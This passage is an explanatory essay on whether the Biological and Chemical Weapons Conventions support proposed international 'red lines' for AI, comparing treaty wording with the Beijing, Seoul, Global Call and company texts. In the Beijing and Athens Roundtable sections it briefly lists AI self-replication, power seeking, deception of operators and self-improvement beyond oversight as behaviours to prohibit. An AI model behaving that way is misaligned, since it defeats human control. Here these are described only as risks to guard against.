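# The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions as a legal basis for AI red lines

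## What do the two weapons conventions forbid, and what is an AI red line?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 are treaties under which almost every state has given up an entire class of weapons. Several proposals to prohibit dangerous AI systems now cite them as a legal foundation. The argument is roughly that states have already promised never to make biological or chemical weapons or help others make them, and that an AI system that helps someone make such a weapon is one more form of help. A ban on that help would therefore only apply law that states accepted decades ago, leaving governments little to negotiate about the principle.

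Whether this holds depends on the wording of the treaties, which is more specific than the usual summaries. The two treaties also differ in ways that matter for AI.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC entered into force in March 1975 and has fifteen articles. In Article I, each member state undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain germs or toxins (poisons that living organisms make, or synthetic copies of them) when the kind or amount held cannot be explained by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The treaty does not define "develop".

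The list of forbidden acts also omits the verb "use". The international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov argues in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, a 2021 commentary for the United Nations, that the treaty still bans use. He points to the preamble, which reaffirms an older prohibition on use, and to the ban on equipment designed for using the agents. He also notes that several Review Conferences, the periodic meetings at which member states assess the treaty, have affirmed that any use without a peaceful purpose effectively violates Article I. Member states thus closed a gap in the text by agreeing on how to read it, without amending it.

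Article III bars member states from transferring the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever", a phrase wide enough to include a company or a terrorist cell. Member states also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" others to manufacture or acquire the items, but this clause lists only "any State, group of States or international organizations", not private persons. The clause also leaves out help with development. The overview in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, merges the two bans and, unlike the article, applies the ban on assistance to "anyone".

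Article IV requires each state to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the acts in Article I (development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention) on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Tuzmukhamedov counts export controls, administrative penalties and criminal law among such measures. Article IV does not require states to make private assistance a separate offence.

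Article X of the BWC, by contrast, commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and gives them a right to take part in it. A government that restricted AI tools for biology in the name of the BWC could expect other members to cite Article X in reply.

The treaty provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation may consult it under Article V or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. Member states later studied possible verification measures and tried to negotiate a binding protocol, but Tuzmukhamedov records that the effort failed to produce a treaty. According to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a working group on strengthening the BWC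 moved on to drafting text in 2025, but procedural deadlock then kept it from adopting a substantive report.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC, which entered into force in 1997, is far longer than the BWC and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to carry it out. Article I of the official text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, covers the same ground as the BWC and also explicitly forbids use and "any military preparations" for use. Article I(1)(d) bars a state from helping, encouraging or inducing "anyone to engage in any activity" that the treaty prohibits to its members. This assistance clause is wider than the BWC's because "anyone" includes private persons and "any activity" includes development.

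Article II defines a chemical weapon as any one of three physical things. The first is toxic chemicals and their precursors (the reactants used to make them), unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The second is munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing those chemicals. The third is equipment specifically designed for direct use with such munitions or devices. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military activities that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

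Article II also defines a chemical weapons production facility, partly by physical capacity. The definition covers equipment and buildings designed, constructed or used to make either chemicals on Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list, or other chemicals that could serve as weapons and have no permitted use above one tonne a year. It excludes plants that can make less than one tonne. Article I requires members to destroy such facilities, and Article V forbids them to build new ones.

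Article VI gives every member the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and requires it to ensure that nobody within its jurisdiction does so for any other purpose. To verify compliance, the treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. The OPCW systematically inspects Schedule 1 chemicals and facilities on site, and combines data monitoring with on-site checks for Schedules 2 and 3. Under Article IX, any member may also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspected government may get as little as twelve hours' notice, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours of the request.

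Article VII of the CWC requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (individuals and entities such as companies) on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, and to enact criminal law to that end. The state must also apply that criminal law to its nationals abroad, but this requirement mentions only natural persons. It therefore covers a chemist who works overseas but does not mention an overseas subsidiary. Because "any activity prohibited to a State Party" includes assistance, the CWC obliges governments to outlaw private help with chemical weapons, while Article IV of the BWC does not explicitly require the equivalent for biological weapons.

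Article XI of the CWC protects trade and science much as Article X of the BWC does. Members must carry out the treaty in a way that "avoids hampering" each other's economic or technological development. They also promise not to use the convention "as grounds for applying any measures other than those provided for, or permitted" under it. The article is about chemistry and doesn't mention computing, so how far it would constrain a rule on AI is debatable. A government that cited the CWC to justify new restrictions on chemical AI tools should be ready to show where the convention allows them.

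### The general purpose criterion

Under both treaties, an agent or chemical is a banned weapon because of the purpose for which someone holds it, whether or not it appears on a list. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject minute amounts of it, under brand names such as Botox, to relax muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. A clinic that keeps a few vials breaks neither convention, because its purpose is medical and the quantity fits that purpose. A laboratory with no patients and no research programme would have no medical reason to make the same toxin in bulk. If it did so to poison people, the toxin would be a weapon under both conventions.

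The drafters had a practical reason to work this way. Biological material can serve peaceful or hostile ends, so "no purely scientific definition of prohibited items is possible", according to PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting states, keeps a list for trade controls, and the CWC has its schedules. But according to the OPCW's text of Article II, the schedules identify chemicals for verification, so a poison missing from every schedule can still be a chemical weapon.

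The criterion has served the treaties well as science has advanced, and it is the strongest basis for the argument for AI red lines. Both treaties cover agents whatever their origin or method of production. If someone makes a new nerve agent to harm people, it is a chemical weapon whether a chemist or an AI system worked out the structure, and the treaty needs no amendment to cover it.

A ban based on purpose is also hard to verify. Inspectors can't observe intentions, so they have to treat the types and quantities of material as evidence of purpose. This works tolerably for germs and chemicals, because an amount can be far more than a hospital could need. It is much less clear what the equivalent evidence would be for software that does thousands of things.

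### Membership

The claim that states have already accepted these bans is nearly right in terms of numbers. UNODA and the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026), the treaty's administrative office, both count 189 states parties and four signatories that have not ratified. SIPRI reports 190 parties after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, but 189 has better support. Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* (2024) listed 187 parties before those two joined, and CBW Events, in its record of the treaty's meetings, numbers Comoros 188th and Kiribati 189th. Eight states remain outside the treaty. Going by the Arms Control Association's list, they are the four signatories (Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria) and four states that never signed (Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel).

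The CWC has slightly more members. The Russian news agency TASS put the number at 193 in a report from the opening of the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026.

| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Acts banned | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, retaining, transferring, assisting | The same acts, plus use and military preparations for use |
| Is use named? | No; Review Conferences have read it into Article I | Yes, in Article I |
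| Who may not be assisted? | States, groups of states, international organisations | Anyone |
| Verification | None; members consult each other or complain to the Security Council | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections, through the OPCW |
| Membership | 189 states parties by UNODA's count | 193 states parties as TASS reported |

### The Geneva Protocol and Resolution 1540

People also cite two other instruments when they speak of a settled norm against these weapons. The older is the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, which prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and of bacteriological methods of warfare. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had already banned poison weapons in war, but armies still used gas widely in the First World War. Delegates to a conference on the arms trade then negotiated the Protocol. The first proposal covered only gas, and biological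 methods were added at Poland's suggestion. The Protocol prohibits using the weapons but not making or keeping them, a gap that the later conventions filled. Tuzmukhamedov counted 38 parties to the BWC that had not joined the Protocol as of 2021. Because the Protocol governs the conduct of war, it has little bearing on a private person who asks a chatbot about ricin.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, directly addresses non-state actors, which are people or groups, such as companies or terrorist cells, that do not act under a state's authority. It forbids all states, including those outside the conventions, to give any support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires governments to adopt and enforce laws that keep such weapons out of private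 hands. Jozef Goldblat, an arms control authority whom Tuzmukhamedov cites, assumed that the drafters of Article III of the BWC meant its ban on assistance to cover groups below the level of the state. The wording does not support this reading very well, and in Tuzmukhamedov's account it was the Security Council that addressed the matter explicitly, nearly thirty years after the BWC came into force. Resolution 1540 is therefore a better authority on help to private weapon makers than the BWC's assistance clause.

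### Whom the treaties bind

Treaties bind states, so a company that trains an AI model is not a party to either convention and cannot violate one as a government can. It can, however, break the national laws that governments must enact under Article IV of the BWC, Article VII of the CWC and Resolution 1540. If a country's law is too narrow to cover the company, or if it has no such law, the treaty still does not bind the company directly, and the government has failed to meet its own obligation.

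None of the fifteen articles of the BWC or the twenty-four of the CWC mentions software, computation or AI, which is unsurprising given their dates. This omission does not settle whether the conventions apply to AI, because the drafters expected science to change. Article XII of the BWC calls for reviews that take account of new scientific and technological developments, and Article VIII of the CWC provides for similar reviews and for a Scientific Advisory Board. But the omission does mean that anyone who says the conventions prohibit something about AI is interpreting them, and has to show which words prohibit it.

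### AI red lines

An AI red line is a proposed absolute prohibition, to be agreed between states, on a use, behaviour or capability of AI systems. Ordinary regulation lets a developer go ahead once the safeguards are good enough, but a red line would apply regardless of safeguards. A company also could not rewrite it, as it can its own safety policy. Unlike the conventions, which are already law, red lines are still proposals.

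The same fear, that an AI system will help somebody turn a germ into a weapon, can lead to quite different prohibitions.

A ban on a use, such as using an AI system to make a biological weapon, applies to the user. A person breaks it by acting for a hostile purpose, which is also the test under the general purpose criterion. The claim about settled law is strongest for this kind of ban, because a state that must forbid its residents to make biological weapons must do so whether or not they use AI.

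A ban on a behaviour applies to what an AI system does, and in practice to whoever builds or runs it. For example, a rule might say that no AI system may give out working instructions for a biological weapon. The system would break this rule whether it gave the instructions to a vaccine researcher or a poisoner, because the rule doesn't depend on the user's purpose. Some bans on behaviour, such as a rule against systems copying themselves without permission, have nothing to do with weapons, and the conventions provide no support for them.

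A ban on a capability prohibits training, or perhaps releasing, a model that could raise a novice's ability to make a biological or chemical weapon beyond a set level. It applies before anyone uses the model. Such a ban relies on two measures. Uplift is the additional ability to make a weapon that a person gains from an AI system, compared with the other means available. A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability in a model at which safeguards or a halt are required. The ban applies even if the developer has no hostile purpose and most users are doctors and students. Under Article I of the BWC, a peaceful justification makes it lawful to hold an agent, so the convention's reasoning does not directly support a rule that disregards purpose. The CWC's rules on production facilities are a closer match because they depend partly on what a plant was built to make. However, those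 rules concern plants for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, while a general AI model has many peaceful uses.

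## Which AI red lines cite the conventions, and in what words?

The three most important documents here are a statement by scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024, a statement by ministers in Seoul two months later, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal from September 2025. The people behind all three cite the conventions, but for different reasons.

A writer who cites a treaty as a source of obligation claims that the states which joined it already owe each other some restraint on AI. This claim depends on the treaty's exact wording and on which states have joined.

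A new agreement can also define its ban by referring to an existing treaty. For example, it could prohibit using AI for anything the CWC prohibits, which would adopt the CWC's definitions and avoid years of argument over what a chemical weapon is. But the duty would come from the new agreement, which would bind only the states that accept it.

Other writers cite a treaty as a precedent, to show that rival powers can agree to give up something dangerous. The Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, serves this purpose just as well as a weapons treaty.

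Only a source of obligation would make an AI prohibition an extension of existing law.

### The Beijing statement, March 2024

AI scientists from China and the West met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research group FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists signatories of the meeting's statement on red lines, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the prominent Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The organisers report that Chinese officials who met the group on the second day "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but the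 scientists signed as individuals and no government signed it.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, on self-replication or self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. On weapons, the scientists wrote that AI must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction ...".

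The part of that sentence about design measures uplift regardless of purpose, so a model that taught a vaccine researcher and a poisoner equally well could cross the line. But the reference to the conventions brings in the general purpose criterion, under which the vaccine researcher's work is lawful. It also widens the red line, because the conventions cover production, stockpiling and transfer. A system that helped someone run a production plant for a known nerve agent might not improve anyone's ability to design a weapon, but it would be helping with something the CWC forbids.

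The treaties therefore supply part of the content of this ban. The scientists did not claim that the BWC or the CWC already obliges anyone to limit AI. As a precedent, they cited the scientific and governmental coordination that, in their view, helped avert nuclear war, rather than either convention. Their proposed enforcement measures are not drawn from the conventions either. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, make access to world markets depend on meeting shared standards, and make developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross the red lines.

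Later texts in the same series refer to the Beijing red lines more than to the treaties. Even the organisers' summary, dated 17 March 2024, reduced the weapons line to systems that "enable building weapons of mass destruction" and omitted the conventions. Participants in Venice later that year wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing, according to a statement excerpted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The 2026 London declaration directly addresses cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises it as a call on states to recognise a common threat and commit to coordinated prevention, and mentions neither convention.

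### The Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024

Of the three documents, only the one from Seoul was endorsed by governments. Ministers of 27 states and a representative of the European Union agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May. The states included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and South Korea. China did not join the statement, although it belongs to both conventions and had joined the declaration from the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

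Paragraph 1.3 cites the conventions after two carefully worded statements about risk. The ministers first say that assessing the risk of an advanced model "may involve" defining and measuring capabilities that could pose severe risks. They then recognise that such risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making, obtaining or using biological or chemical weapons, or their means of delivery. Finally, they "affirm the continuing importance of acting consistently with relevant international law", such as the CWC, the BWC, Resolution 1540 and human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations".

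The ministers' statement comes closest to citing the treaties as a source of obligation, since it treats them as law in force. But the obligations are ones that each state already had. The ministers do not say that releasing a model with the dangerous capability would breach a convention, or that a convention requires governments to stop such a release. They do not connect their sentence about states' legal obligations to their sentence about the risk from what a model can do.

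The risk sentence's wording is also closer to Resolution 1540 than to the BWC. "Non-state actors" and "means of delivery" are central terms in the resolution, whereas the BWC's assistance clause covers only help to states and international organisations (see the previous section). The resolution contains the legal duty that best fits the danger described in Seoul.

Because of its closing phrase, the sentence committed none of the 27 states to anything new, so all of them could sign it even though their treaty obligations differed. Israel, one of the 27, never signed the BWC and so had no obligations under it. It signed the CWC in 1993 but has not ratified it, so it had only a signatory's duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Resolution 1540 binds Israel regardless. The other 26 states are parties to both conventions and fully bound by them. Diplomats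 routinely use formulas of this kind, so this one may not have been written for Israel.

The Seoul statement is also not a red line, because the ministers wrote of thresholds at which risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", which could allow developers to proceed once the mitigations are in place. The ministers hoped to develop proposals for such thresholds before the next summit, but the declaration from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained none.

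### The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a short public appeal that two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched as the UN General Assembly met in September 2025. It had more than 200 signatories at launch, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, and the campaign now counts over 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao signed again, as did staff of the companies that a ban would affect, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The signatories also include former presidents and ministers, but no governments.

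Neither convention appears in the appeal itself. Its signatories warn of "engineered pandemics" among other dangers and want red lines that "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". The conventions could be among those frameworks, as could many others. One signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, is a former director-general of the OPCW and accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. In the remark the campaign prints beside his name, he appeals to a "vital common interest" in preventing harm but does not mention the CWC.

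The campaign cites the treaties in the frequently asked questions (FAQ) on its website. The FAQ covers events of 2026, which shows that the organisers have revised it since the launch, and they warn that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. It is therefore better evidence of what the organisers now argue than of what the signatories agreed to.

In the FAQ, the organisers use the conventions in two ways. One is in an example of a possible red line, a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction or that violate" the two conventions. As in the Beijing statement, the conventions help define what is banned. The FAQ omits Beijing's word "substantially", so on its face any help would count. The ban also applies only to deployment, while the neighbouring example on self-replication covers "development and deployment". A company that trained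 a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and kept it in-house would not break the weapons rule as worded. The organisers add that the campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

The organisers cite the conventions as precedents to argue that international red lines are possible. They note that states negotiated the BWC during the Cold War despite mutual hostility, and that the CWC's verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also list the Montreal Protocol, the ban on anti-personnel mines and a treaty on the high seas. These examples show that rivals can reach agreement, but agreement does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the BWC and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of it.

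The next question in the FAQ is "Are we starting from scratch?" The organisers answer no and list existing efforts, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the EU's AI Act, an understanding between the United States and China that humans should control nuclear weapons, and companies' own pledges. The list omits the BWC and the CWC, although one would expect an argument from settled law here. It also omits the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which governments mentioned both conventions. It cites the Beijing statement in support of limits on systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight, but doesn't mention that statement's line on weapons.

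The organisers may have left out the conventions because they understood the question to be about red lines on AI, and the conventions predate the technology. But on that understanding, the conventions are not existing AI law that only needs extending, and the campaign best placed to argue from settled law has not done so here. When the organisers discuss enforcement, they propose the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model for a verification body, rather than the OPCW, which carries out inspections under the CWC. They do credit the OPCW with expertise, and suggest that its March 2026 report on how people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons could help shape future red lines.

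### Can an AI system violate a convention?

The Beijing scientists and the organisers of the Global Call both use the word "violate", but only member states can violate a convention. A rule that no AI system may violate the BWC therefore prohibits nothing if read literally.

The Beijing sentence can also be read to mean that AI systems must not increase the ability of "actors" to violate the conventions. That reading would give the words some effect where the actor is a government with a secret weapons programme, but it would not cover terrorists, who aren't parties to any treaty. The terrorist case, which worries most supporters of red lines, therefore falls under the other half of the sentence, on helping actors to design weapons, which doesn't depend on a treaty.

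Most readers will take the phrase more loosely, to mean that an AI system should not do what the conventions forbid states to do. A drafter could write this into a treaty quite easily by borrowing from Article VII of the CWC. The rule might say that nobody may deploy an AI system that carries out "any activity prohibited to a State Party" or helps someone else to do so. Even this version leaves open who is responsible when the system acts and whose purpose counts, since the system has no laboratory or germs of its own.

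### Documents that describe the danger without the treaties

Several better-known documents address the same danger without citing the conventions. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 states, including China, and the EU expressed particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology but mentioned neither treaty. China joined this declaration but not the text that cites the treaties, though nothing suggests that the citation was the reason.

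President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a class of powerful models partly by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards, and companies had to report to the government on training such models. The order did not use the treaties' definitions. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

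The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as one of the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, and it describes that risk in terms of whether a model lowers barriers for malicious actors.

Companies define their capability thresholds in similar terms. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defined their thresholds by the help a model gives people with limited training or resources. None of these thresholds depends on what the BWC or the CWC prohibits.

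The organisers of the Global Call say that companies have begun to put red lines into practice through these three frameworks. They quote OpenAI's commitment, for models with critical abilities in cyberattack, to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This example shows the limits of their claim, because OpenAI committed only to a pause and set the condition for ending it.

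The most recent American text is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company is to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this work. The controls are to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". None of the commitments refers to a treaty or specifies a capability that a model must never have.

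A practical reason for leaving the conventions out of documents like these is that a company testing a model needs to know how much help is too much, and neither treaty contains a measure of that. Governments and companies have been able to write rules about AI and weapons without relying on the conventions, though this doesn't show that the drafters thought the treaties irrelevant.

| Document | Who is behind it | Conventions named | How the text uses them |
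|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | President Biden; revoked January 2025 | Neither, in its definition of dangerous models | Not used; the definition measures uplift |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states, including China, and the EU | Neither | Not used |
| IDAIS Beijing statement, March 2024 | Individual scientists | Both | Content of the ban |
| AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU, without China | Both, with Resolution 1540 | Existing obligations, which the ministers reaffirm |
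| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2025 versions | The companies | Neither, in their weapons thresholds | Not used; the thresholds measure uplift |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | European Commission; voluntary for companies | Neither, in its description of weapons risk | Not used |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, appeal of September 2025 | Individuals and organisations | Neither | Not used |
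| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, later FAQ | The campaign's organisers | Both | Content of an example ban; precedent |
| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Neither, in its four commitments | Not used |

### The end-2026 deadline

The signatories of the Global Call wanted governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In the FAQ, the organisers suggest two less demanding outcomes by that date. The General Assembly could take up a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could start treaty negotiations through a joint ministerial statement.

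No government text appears to have met even the lower standard by early December 2026. The closest was a call on 22 September by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. They also urged UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call stops well short of launching negotiations, and crossing its thresholds would lead states to meet but would not itself be prohibited. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

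On 9 November six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the earlier efforts it builds on as the companies' pledges from Seoul, a Security Council meeting on AI and the September call by the 21 countries, but includes no weapons treaty among them. Ten AI companies also signed, promising outside testing and a means of shutting models down. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the Global Call, said the declaration lacked teeth.

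Autonomous weapons, another of the FAQ's examples, had their own diplomatic process, but it made little more progress. Seven countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules at a UN weapons conference in Geneva in November. According to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference instead agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that three days later the UN Secretary-General was still pressing governments to establish AI safeguards by late 2027. That is nearly a year after the Global Call's deadline.

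## Did the weapons bans make an AI prohibition easier to accept?

No government had agreed to an AI red line on weapons by early December 2026, so the conventions have not made such a prohibition easy to accept. The conventions could still have made it easier to accept than other red lines, and people who cite them generally assume they did. They reason that states regard the bans on biological and chemical weapons as settled, that a rule against AI help with those weapons looks like part of the same ban, and that states accept a new rule more readily when it resembles one they already accept.

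These claims are about how governments behave, so treaty wording can't prove them. The evidence comes from how states have treated the two bans, from earlier campaigns that appealed to the authority of an older rule, and from how governments have responded to AI red lines that aren't based on a weapons treaty.

### How settled are the bans?

Very few states remain outside the two conventions, and customary international law prohibits even those states from using the weapons. Customary law consists of practices that states follow because they consider them legally required, and it binds states that never joined the relevant treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, concluded in a 2005 study that custom forbids the use of biological and chemical weapons in every armed conflict, including civil wars. On that reading, Israel, which has ratified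 neither convention, may not use either kind of weapon.

However, the ICRC's rules cover use in war. This is the most widely accepted part of the norm, but also the furthest from what an AI company does. An AI red line would restrict help with designing or making a weapon, and the person seeking help might have no part in any war. States' duties in that situation come mainly from the conventions and Resolution 1540.

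Governments have also broken both bans. In 1979, anthrax from the secret Soviet biological weapons programme escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out several more attacks with sarin and chlorine. Bashar al-Assad's government denied them all.

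At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the CWC. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accused Russian operatives of the 2018 attack in England with the nerve agent Novichok, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. It cited as further evidence of Russian violations the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020, and said that another toxin had "highly likely" killed him in 2024. Britain also endorsed a Ukrainian report that Russian troops use riot control agents on the battlefield, which the CWC forbids as a method of warfare, and wanted the OPCW itself to identify those responsible. Britain was more cautious about Sudan, saying that the allegations there would be grave "if substantiated" and urging the Sudanese government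 to complete its own investigation.

Russia denies the poisonings and says Ukraine is the side using toxic chemicals at the front. Sudan's government rejects the allegations that the United States formally made against it in 2025.

Lawyers' standard reply to a record like this is that a state confirms a rule when it excuses its conduct as an exception to that rule. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. A government that denies the act concedes even more, since it claims no right to do it. Iraq came closest to openly defending its conduct. In 1988, after years of Iraqi gas attacks on Iran, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, acknowledged them and said that Iran had used gas first. No government since has openly claimed a right to use such weapons.

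Governments' denials are good evidence of what they will say in public but poor evidence of what they do, as the Soviet programme shows. The denials are still of some use to supporters of red lines, because a government that never defends poison gas in public would struggle to argue openly for AI systems that help people make it. The norm may well be strong enough to get governments to sign a statement, although they might not comply with it.

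Compliance depends more on institutions, according to Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military studies at the University of Copenhagen. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, she contrasts chemical weapons with expanding bullets, which the Hague Peace Conference banned in 1899 because of the wounds they cause. Many colonial powers argued that the ban covered only wars among European nations, and weak enforcement let them act on that reading. The prohibition on gas was also weak at first, and many states attached reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. In Trabucco's account, it became a strong taboo once the CWC banned possession and gave the OPCW intrusive inspection powers. Copying the CWC's wording into an AI red line would not create a comparable inspection body.

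### Does a rule on AI look like part of the same ban?

Some specialists think the weapons bans made an AI prohibition easier to accept. In December 2025 The Future Society, one of the groups behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, held the seventh Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, in London. Seventy-six experts from sixteen countries attended a closed session on red lines. They came from governments, universities, civil society groups, leading AI companies, national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO.

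The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the organisers' summary of the session, calls weapons a "unique opportunity" for agreement because treaties already set red lines there. Several participants wanted to tie AI rules to the BWC, the CWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than negotiate new treaties that might turn out weaker. The organisers say the ideas in their summary had notable support but not full consensus.

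When participants discussed weapons, they could start from an agreed idea of the harm. They had no comparable treaty for loss of control, meaning AI systems that deceive their operators, copy themselves or improve themselves beyond human oversight. They proposed that regulators hold companies to the limits in their own safety policies. They also disagreed about where to draw a line, because AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems and any cut-off would look arbitrary.

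The participants did not find the politics much easier, though. In both areas they named competition between the United States and China as an obstacle, and they thought it would hinder both extending old weapons agreements and negotiating new ones. The summary adds that the strategic value of offensive weapons creates "strong disincentives for restraint". This is odd in an argument from settled law, because nearly every state has renounced biological and chemical weapons whatever their strategic value. The participants may have had nuclear weapons in mind, which the summary groups with the others. If they meant biological and chemical weapons, they doubted the norm the argument relies on.

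Participants broadly agreed that the practical way forward for all the red lines was to put safeguards into procurement rules, financing terms, sector regulation and model laws that countries could adapt. They did not expect the conventions to make this work unnecessary. The session is only modest evidence, because The Future Society campaigns for red lines and chose whom to invite, and its summary does not report how many participants held each view. But it does show that people who want red lines see the treaties as an advantage for one of them.

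An AI prohibition can also differ in form from the weapons bans even when it covers the same subject. Trabucco lists several reasons why AI is harder to regulate than chemical weapons were. Software developed for civilian purposes can serve military ones. Inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and watch their destruction, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces. She is writing about weapons that select their own targets, which states still disagree on how to define, but the problems of dual use and verification apply equally to a general model that answers questions about chemistry. A minister can see at once why a ban on making nerve gas should cover helping to make it, but would need much more argument to accept that the same reasoning supports restricting a chatbot used mostly by students and office workers.

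### Grafting and the campaign against landmines

Red-line campaigners are attempting what Richard Price called grafting in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), his study of the campaign against anti-personnel landmines. Grafting means attaching a new norm to an established one, partly by pointing to a real connection between the two and partly by deliberate persuasion.

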